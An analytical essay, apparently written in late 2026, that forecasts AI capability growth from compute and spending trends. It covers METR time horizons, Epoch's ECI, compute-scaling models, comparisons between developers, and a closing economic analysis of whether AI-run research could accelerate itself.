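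On November 20, METR released an updated plot, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. Models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecaster who starts from the new suite should recompute the trend line from that suite's first value rather than join the old and new series, because the January revision alone changed the trend.

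The ECI can be used to estimate horizons above 16 hours indirectly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* applies the rule of about five points per doubling to the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would then double every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would double every 3.7 months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version similarly to estimate that the most capable models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

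Naam doubts that such hours mean much outside a benchmark. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work, he calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments, and about 9 minutes for Google. He finds that estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or almost three years at the seven-month rate.

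The trend inside OpenAI depends on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An S-shaped curve through each month's two points puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely moved, from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for a curve, and researchers may have begun to hand over harder work as the agents improved. Still, the agents seem to have become better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, a pattern that METR's charts don't show.

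### Tying the horizon to compute

A line drawn against the calendar can't respond to a change in spending. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the calendar with compute. Let $Y$ be the 50% time horizon, $C$ the compute for training, $E$ the compute for experiments, and $A$ the multiplier from better algorithms, so that $AC$ is effective compute. The model has two equations:

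$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand equation makes the horizon some smooth function $F$ of effective compute alone. The right-hand equation comes from the economics of innovation. Dividing it by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to $E^\lambda / A^\beta$. Progress is faster with more experiments but slows as improvements accumulate, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

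Write $g$ for a growth rate, and $\gamma$ for the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Differentiating the equation for the horizon gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Now suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If $E^\lambda$ grows faster than $A^\beta$, algorithmic progress speeds up, and if it grows more slowly, progress slows down. The two pull each other into balance where $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, so algorithms end up improving at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent growth rates, most of this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute $R$, the result is

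$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

The horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The ratio of their growth rates was therefore roughly constant too, which makes $F$ a power law. If that ratio doesn't change, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The paper puts $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and takes a value of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ from a separate study of OpenAI. With unchanged algorithms, ten times as much training compute would then make the horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also rises tenfold and researchers find the algorithmic improvements this makes possible, the horizon would become 7.7 times as long. Almost half of compute's effect therefore comes from better algorithms.

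### What halving does

In the seven-month example, halving compute growth lengthens the doubling time to 14 months. The horizon then doubles five times by December 2031 instead of ten, and reaches about 380 hours, a little over two months of work rather than six years. Halving the growth rate reduces the total growth factor to its square root (from 1,024 to 32 here), so fast trends lose the most. With a four-month doubling time, the same change cuts the December 2031 horizon from 2.2 million hours to about 5,200.

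Whitfill and colleagues ran the calculation with OpenAI's compute forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. On this path, AI would first complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the uncorrected trend. It would reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than on the uncorrected trend.

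The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the path to them lies after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction $f$ of its old rate at time $T$, a milestone that the old trend would have reached at time $t$ slips by

$$(t - T)\left(\tfrac{1}{f} - 1\right)$$

With growth halved, each increase in the horizon after $T$ takes twice as long. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% horizon, so when the slowdown begins it must still grow more to reach a given task length.

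### Llama and Qwen

To test whether $\gamma$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They used two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

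If the theory holds, the lines for all families and benchmarks should be straight and parallel. The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation ($R^2 = 0.906$).

The lines flattened somewhat among the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a model with the best balance of parameters and text would have needed to reach the same prediction error. Replacing the actual compute figures with these raised the $R^2$ to 0.949.

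A curve that bends downward fits better still, at 0.972, and implies that each further increase in compute extends the task horizon a little less. With this curve, the delay that slower compute growth causes in reaching one-week tasks at 50% success grows from two years to seven, because developers need more compute to reach a given horizon and have to acquire it at the slower rate.

The slope agrees reasonably well with the previous chapter's. Llama 3.1 gained about 7 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. If every five points double the horizon, that gain makes it 2.6 times as long, close to the paper's 2.8. But the evidence partly overlaps, because one of the paper's two model families was also used in the previous chapter. Neither family includes models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which have led progress since late 2024. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their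 test decisive either.

### Growing together

Two quantities that both grow exponentially will be proportional on a logarithmic scale, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the same reasoning would imply that hiring drives the horizon. We therefore can't infer from the historical trends what would happen if compute growth slowed and everything else carried on as before.

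The test on Llama and Qwen is better evidence because the developers changed the compute within each family while keeping the algorithms fixed. It supports the model's direct path from training compute to the horizon. Because the algorithms were fixed, it can't support the model's other path, from experimental compute to better algorithms.

If algorithms kept improving at their old pace while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by only about a quarter ($0.5 / 1.95 \approx 0.26$). In the seven-month example, the horizon would then reach about 2,100 hours, a full year of work, in December 2031.

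An appendix to the paper covers an intermediate case in which human researchers and experimental compute both contribute to algorithmic progress. If hiring continues at its old rate, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by 45%, which gives a horizon of about 540 hours. The paper leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, and explicitly rules out that they could keep accelerating progress without more compute. If AI labor grows much faster than staff numbers have, the correction is too large.

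This model predicts a sharper slowdown than the previous chapter did because slower compute growth also limits experiments, which slows algorithmic progress. If spending growth fades, the leading developers' compute grows about 2.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. The table of ECI gains held the pace of algorithmic progress fixed, so the yearly gain fell by only 15–20%. In the Whitfill model, the horizon's growth falls by 40%. Evidence that many improvements only help at scale supports the larger correction. But capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which supports the smaller one. The right correction is probably somewhere between them.

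### Whether compute sped up after 2024

The horizon's doubling time shortened after 2024, and the ECI began rising faster at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, up about 90% from 8 points a year before. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have sped up by a similar amount.

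Compute growth doesn't seem to have sped up. OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 lies close to a straight line on Whitfill and colleagues' logarithmic chart, and its total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If compute quadruples each year, a seven-month doubling time for the horizon means 0.86 doublings of the horizon per doubling of compute, while a four-month doubling time means 1.5. So the conversion rate changed, contrary to the model's assumption that it stays constant.

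If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, they would have reached just under two hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which was 2.7 doublings ahead of that trend. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation. Epoch AI estimated that their effect on some benchmarks was equivalent to about ten times as much compute. With the paper's slope, a one-time gain of that size would make horizons 2.8 times as long, which is 1.5 doublings. Reasoning models could therefore account for a bit more than half of the lead. The rest could come from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, other new methods and measurement error.

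If the gain happened only once, the horizon stays above the earlier trend but grows at the old rate again. If developers keep finding similar gains, the faster rate continues. The table applies both possibilities to the compute paths from the chapter on spending, assuming that each trend continues until the end of 2026 and that fourfold compute growth produced each trend.

| Leading developers' compute, end of 2026 to end of 2031 | December 2031, from a 7-month trend | December 2031, from a 4-month trend |
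|---|---|---|
| 1,024 times (fourfold every year) | 12,000 hours | 2.2 million hours |
| 60 times (spending growth fades) | 1,100 hours | 32,000 hours |
| 18 times (spending stays flat) | 380 hours | 5,200 hours |

On the fading path, the horizon is about half a year of work in the seven-month column and 16 years in the four-month column. Correcting for compute makes the four-month trend much less absurd, but a forecaster still has to choose a conversion rate. The recent speed-up began with a new method that started from very little compute, so the seven-month column seems the safer center for a forecast, with substantial probability on values well above it.

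There are signs of a further acceleration at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

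METR's statement covers training compute, but in the Whitfill model compute for experiments matters almost as much. Anthropic's spending on research compute, including training, grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. With chips 30% more cost-effective, that buys 6.5 times the compute. Compared with fourfold growth, the model would predict 35% faster progress if both uses grew that fast, and 17% if only experiments did. The measured acceleration is 90%, so on these rough numbers compute alone explains between a fifth and two-fifths of it. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considers that number very uncertain. That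 estimate is compatible only with the lower end of the range for compute.

There are also reasons to think that 1.9 overstates the change. According to Infobae, METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could explain the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models now rule out that explanation. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch AI's rate for the frontier as a whole, so the pace does not yet seem to have doubled across the field.

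### Updating the paper's forecast

OpenAI has expanded its plans since Whitfill and colleagues used them. Its internal forecast for 2027 implies that its data center power will grow about 2.5-fold a year. If each gigawatt also continues to deliver a third more compute every year, OpenAI's compute will grow about 3.3-fold a year. That would slow the task-length trend slightly at most through 2027, lengthening its doubling time from seven months to about eight.

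Larger spending plans for later years would help less than the dollar figures suggest, because the horizon's growth depends on how fast compute grows rather than on how much there is. If OpenAI had twice as much research compute in 2030 as the paper assumed, the horizon that year would be about 1.85 times as long. Postponing the slowdown by a year has a clearer effect. If growth halves when the slowdown comes, the delay brings every later milestone forward by a year.

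The horizon's current lead over the paper's trend changes the forecast more than the new plans do. The paper's trend, without a compute slowdown, reaches one-month tasks in 2029. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every seven months, the horizon reaches one month in the spring of 2028. If compute growth halves at the start of that year, the milestone slips by about four months rather than four years. One-month tasks at 80% success would come later. Naam's chart shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026. From there, the horizon reaches one month in mid-2029 without the slowdown and in late 2030 with it.

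Forecasts for longer tasks are still sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth. Without one, the seven-month trend reaches a year of work (2,000 hours) at 50% success in June 2030. A slowdown at the start of 2028 would move that to about October 2032, beyond the end of the forecast. Slower construction of chip factories and power plants would matter most in the last years of the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues have put their model online as a tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a path for the time horizon, but its conversion rate comes from data up to 2025, so anyone who uses it for 2031 should also try a faster rate.

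## Checking whether the biggest spenders have the best models

The forecasts so far use data on the leading developers over time, in which almost everything rises together. Comparing developers at a single date avoids this shared trend. If investment alone predicted capability, the developer with the most compute would have the best model, and the others would rank in order of their compute.

The compute figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover research, training and inference. The ECI scores are all from the September 1, 2026 edition, so they are comparable.

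| Developer | Compute at end of 2025, million H100-equivalents (90% range) | Best ECI score, end of 2025 | Best ECI score, mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
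| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

At the end of 2025, only Meta and xAI were out of order. With $d$ for the difference between a developer's two ranks and $n = 5$ developers, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{120} = 0.9$$

A random ordering would do this well about 4% of the time. By August 2026, Anthropic had moved from third place to first, and the correlation with end-2025 compute had fallen to 0.6. A random ordering would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in six. The compute ranks are also uncertain, because the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely.

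Compute also predicts only small gaps between these developers. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as xAI. The slope from the Llama models is 10 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, which would put OpenAI 4.5 points ahead. The frontier gains that much in about four months, so releasing a model a few months late can reverse the order.

Capital expenditure is a much worse guide. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year, but its Nova Pro model scored 124 in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had 143. Amazon and Microsoft own much of the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use, so their capital expenditure helps build other companies' models. The same is partly true of Google. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), about half of Google's AI compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute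 at 46%, but it could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after a training run that aimed for another tenfold increase in compute. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices Lockwood lists for GPT-4o.

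GPT-5 followed in August and scored 150, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

The saving came from post-training, the later rounds that teach a model to reason. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining (learning to predict text) as for post-training. The tenfold gain from reasoning methods then let them cut pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million.

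OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model take longer and cost more, and the company was in a hurry. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which it would have seen as a disaster.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models that set a new standard used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs meanwhile grew about fivefold a year, so the best models were often not the ones trained with the most compute.

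Defenders of scaling have two replies. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as its pretraining compute predicted. GPT-4.5 also scored 11.4 points higher on the ECI than the original GPT-4, with about ten times the compute. But the two models were almost two years apart, and better methods should have added something to the gain from compute.

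The other, stronger reply is that a final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. A forecast based on research spending would have correctly favored GPT-5, even though ranking the models by their final training runs would have put GPT-4.5 first. Research compute is therefore the better input for a forecast, though outsiders can estimate it only roughly.

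### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. At the end of that year, its best model was five ECI points, or about four months, behind OpenAI's. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, well within the margin of error. The two companies have stayed close since. In November, the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

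Anthropic drew level with OpenAI on 42% of its budget, but this is weaker evidence against the claim that spending buys capability than it looks, because the two companies differed less in compute than in spending. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW, and OpenAI had no reason to overstate a competitor's capacity. Anthropic rents many chips designed by Google and Amazon, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's, and it may have added much of its capacity too late in the year to add much to its annual spending.

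The two companies also use their compute differently. Serving around a billion users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, leaving roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. If that share was 60%, it had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for this work, four-fifths as many as OpenAI. At the Llama slope, the remaining gap corresponds to one ECI point.

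Anthropic was also growing fast while it built Fable 5. It reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Its success is therefore good evidence against ranking developers by total spending, but weak evidence against ranking them by research compute.

### Meta

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. Its best model was Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 14 points lower than Grok 4 and 22 lower than GPT-5.2 Pro. Maverick was eight months old by then, but it was already about 12 points behind the best model when it was released. Meta trained a far larger version, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100 chips and never released it.

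Epoch AI estimates that about a quarter of those chips were not yet running, and that Meta's recommendation systems used roughly half of the rest. That left Meta's AI laboratory with about a million H100-equivalents, including a small amount of rented compute. Early in 2025, Meta said most of that year's capex would go to its core business.

This explains why Meta didn't lead, but not why it was so far behind. At the end of 2024, its laboratory had about 248,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic had about 209,000. A year later, Anthropic's best model scored 17 points higher than Meta's. So the gap remains even when we count only the laboratory's compute and allow a year for it to improve the models.

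Meta's results improved after it rebuilt the laboratory. In 2025 it hired researchers from its competitors and paid $15 billion in a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 152.6, almost 20 points more than Maverick had a year earlier. The frontier rose 14 points over the same period, so Meta's gap to the best model shrank from about 12 points to 6.

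Meta's spending brought results, but late and only after the company changed its staff and methods. The new staff and a fourfold increase in compute arrived in the same year, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Llama 4 suggests that the extra compute would have helped much less without the new staff.

Meta has made little further progress toward the lead. Its Muse Spark 1.2 was seven points behind Fable 5 in August. Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta is developing a business to rent out its computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in May that the company could do this if it had overbuilt. If Meta rents out chips, a forecaster should subtract them from Meta's compute and add them to the customer's.

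### xAI

xAI has already gone down that road. It had the least compute of the five developers at the end of 2025, but used nearly all of it for its own models. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and GPT-5's at $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, and labels both estimates speculative. If they are right, Grok 4 used between seven and eight times as much as GPT-5. It came within a point of the best score when it appeared in July 2025, and GPT-5 scored three points more a month later.

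A very large training run therefore did not give xAI the lead. But xAI was founded only in 2023, and two years later it had almost caught up with companies that had been developing models for much longer. It ranked fifth in compute but fourth in capability. Over 2025, its compute tripled and its best score rose by 16 points, while OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold and its best score rose by 12. xAI could adopt many improvements that others had already found, while OpenAI had to find the next one itself.

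Anthropic's $15-billion-a-year deal for Colossus 1 began in May 2026 and includes part of Colossus 2. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October, and has a $150-million-a-month deal with the startup Reflection AI. The three deals total about $28 billion a year, more than twice the $12.7 billion that SpaceX spent on AI capex in 2025. In a heading in his newsletter *AI #196*, Zvi suggests that SpaceX should probably give up and serve the compute.

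The deal suggests that Anthropic can earn more from each chip than xAI can. If chips were all that mattered, they would be worth about as much to both companies, and xAI would have little reason to part with them. Anthropic's advantage may be better research, but it could also be more customers. Anthropic was short of compute to serve its customers, and xAI had far fewer.

xAI also kept a lot. Epoch AI estimates that it still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, nearly twice as much as six months earlier. Grok 4.6 scored nine points more than Grok 4, though it was still six behind the leader.

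### Four months behind, for much less

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. It is an open-weight model, which means Moonshot publishes its parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to score higher, in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than the best models from Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in the table, although the margins of error overlap.

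The lag varies between releases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, scored 149.2 in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5 passed that level. DeepSeek claimed a lag of three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

These developers use far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is about one-ninetieth of Grok 4's total and one-eleventh of GPT-5's. Kimi K2.5 scored one point higher than Grok 4 and two points lower than GPT-5.

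The lag in such examples is roughly what a difference in compute would produce, so they are weak evidence that the leaders waste their money. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage over China at about ten times the compute and about seven months in capability. At the Llama slope, a tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 10 points, which the frontier takes between eight and nine months to gain. The best open-weight models do somewhat better than that.

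Followers can do better because they don't pay to search for methods that work. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Suppose a leader tries ten methods at $50 million each, finds one that works and spends $200 million on the final run, for a total of $700 million. A follower that learns which method worked can skip the other nine and spend only $250 million, even if it repeats the successful experiment.

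Waiting also makes the final training run cheaper, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. A follower can train on a stronger model's output, as DistilBERT's developers did.

Moonshot and DeepSeek's low budgets depend on other labs having gone first, so they don't show that the frontier would keep advancing if the leaders spent as little. If the leaders froze their spending, followers would probably catch up within a year and then have to pay for finding new advances themselves.

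### A regression on 809 models

The result of comparing five companies depends a lot on chance and on which companies are chosen. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard. The MIT researchers calculated each model's training compute from its number of parameters and training tokens, and measured its capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark.

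They then fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta\log_{10}C + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the score after correcting for guesses, $C$ is training compute, $\delta$ is an effect shared by all models released in the same period, $\nu$ is an effect shared by all models from the same developer, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, and includes private methods, better data and access to stronger models to learn from.

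The estimate for $\beta$ is 0.79, so a model that would have scored 50% scores 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing the other effects by $\beta$ converts them into compute. Models from the last of the three periods had an advantage of 0.69 over those from the first, which is equivalent to $10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$ times the compute.

To estimate each factor's contribution, Mertens and colleagues calculated how much it improves the fit, averaged over every order in which the factors can be added. Training compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and the release period about 7%. The remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

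Among models from the same developer, after accounting for compute and release period, the 10th-percentile model would have needed 41 times more compute to perform as well as the 90th-percentile model. The five developers in the table differ in compute by less than a factor of three, so differences between individual models can easily outweigh differences in compute budgets.

The developer effects don't show which developer is best, either. Microsoft's models, most of them small, made about 60 times better use of compute than small developers' models did, and DeepSeek's made 2.3 times better use. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are 0.81, 0.74 and 0.89, with standard errors of about 0.7 each, which are too large to rank the three.

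Compute explains progress at the frontier much better. The top model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the top model of the last was GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. On the equation's scale, that is a rise of 2.5. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone accounts for a rise of 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3.

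That result is a much weaker guide to future progress than to past progress. The sample ends a month after GPT-4.5 came out and five months before GPT-5 beat it with less training compute. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because nobody had published how much compute the models use while reasoning. When they put these back in, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. They relied on outside estimates of size and training data for large proprietary models such as GPT-4.5, but got similar results when they repeated the analysis without those models.

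The earlier experiments with Transformers showed that some methods work only at large scale, and the regression also attributes the gains from such methods to compute. Additional compute made less difference among the larger models. A tenfold increase raised the score by 0.47 on the equation's scale in the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute, compared with 1.10 in the other half. Each half has only 61 models, but the difference fits the weak relation between compute and rank among the leaders.

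In the same data, developers who followed needed far less training compute to reach lower levels of capability. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop.

### The height of the frontier and the name at the top

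From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 models set a new ECI record, and OpenAI released ten of them. OpenAI held the record for all but about 40 days of that period. It was always first or second in compute, so a forecaster who picked the biggest user of compute would have done well. Several of the ten were "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each answer, and money can buy that compute too.

The leads were short, though. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much longer than three months. In 2026 it became harder to tell which company was ahead. Anthropic took the record in June, OpenAI led in September, and the two were level in November. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and Zvi reported in *AI #192* that it topped the new version of the Artificial Analysis index. The index is an imperfect guide to usefulness. In December's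 *AI #197*, Zvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also the three biggest users of compute at the end of 2025. Compute use predicted which companies would compete for first place a year later, but not their order. Anyone using compute forecasts to predict the leader in 2031 should spread the probability over three or four companies, with only a modestly higher probability for the one expected to have the most compute.

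The capability of the best models is easier to forecast because compute changes far more over time than it differs between leading developers. On the fading path, the leaders' compute grows 60-fold by the end of 2031. At the Llama slope, that adds about 18 points before any improvement in methods, four times the gap between OpenAI and xAI at the end of 2025. Which company does the spending matters little for this forecast, as long as at least one leader turns its compute into research as well as the best have so far.

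Compute would better predict which developer leads if it became concentrated. A developer with ten times as much research compute as its nearest rival would have an expected lead of about 10 points, or more than eight months, and would be much less likely to lose first place because of a late release or a weak model.

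## Adjusting for AI-run research and for deliberate pauses

A forecast based only on investment assumes that people do the research and that companies use the chips they buy. But in 2026, AI agents took over part of the research at the leading developers, which could make capability grow faster than forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training that year, which could slow it down.

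### When progress speeds itself up

The research equation in the previous chapter had compute as its only input. To include AI researchers, it also needs labor, $L$. Whitfill and colleagues write this version in an appendix:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The new term $\alpha$ is labor's share of research effort, and the other symbols mean what they did before.

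Suppose AI systems do all the labor on a fixed number of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. Replacing $L$ with $A$, holding $E$ fixed and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithms:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$$

Progress speeds itself up only if this exponent is positive, which means

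$$\alpha\,\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use 0.67 for $\alpha$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, both from an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The product is about 0.64, so algorithms would keep improving, but ever more slowly. If $\lambda = 1$, the growth rate of their efficiency would drop by 23% with each doubling.

If the product is above 1, the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually bend such curves into an S shape long before then, but that nobody knows where the frictions begin for automated AI research.

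Both inputs are uncertain. On a steady path, $\lambda/\beta$ equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1 and the product 0.67. If algorithms instead improve fivefold a year, the rate that corresponds to the Llama slope, the product is 0.98. The product is 1.4 at Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, and 0.25 at the 1.5-fold rate from the small-scale experiments. Whether AI research can accelerate without more chips therefore depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic improvement.

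Labor's share could be much lower than 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. A company that spends its money well pays for each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, so $\alpha$ might be closer to a third, which would halve the product. The share could also shrink as AI labor becomes plentiful, because even a thousand AI researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The one attempt to measure how well labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. To learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

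### If compute grows too

The condition describes a world with no new chips, which none of the spending paths in this forecast resembles. If compute for experiments and for running AI researchers both grow at rate $g$, the growth rate of algorithms settles at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda/\beta}{1-\alpha\lambda/\beta}\;g \approx 2.6\,g$$

In the compute-only version, the rate of algorithmic progress was $0.95g$. With compute quadrupling every year, algorithms would improve 37-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. The loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it still makes algorithmic progress 2.75 times as fast.

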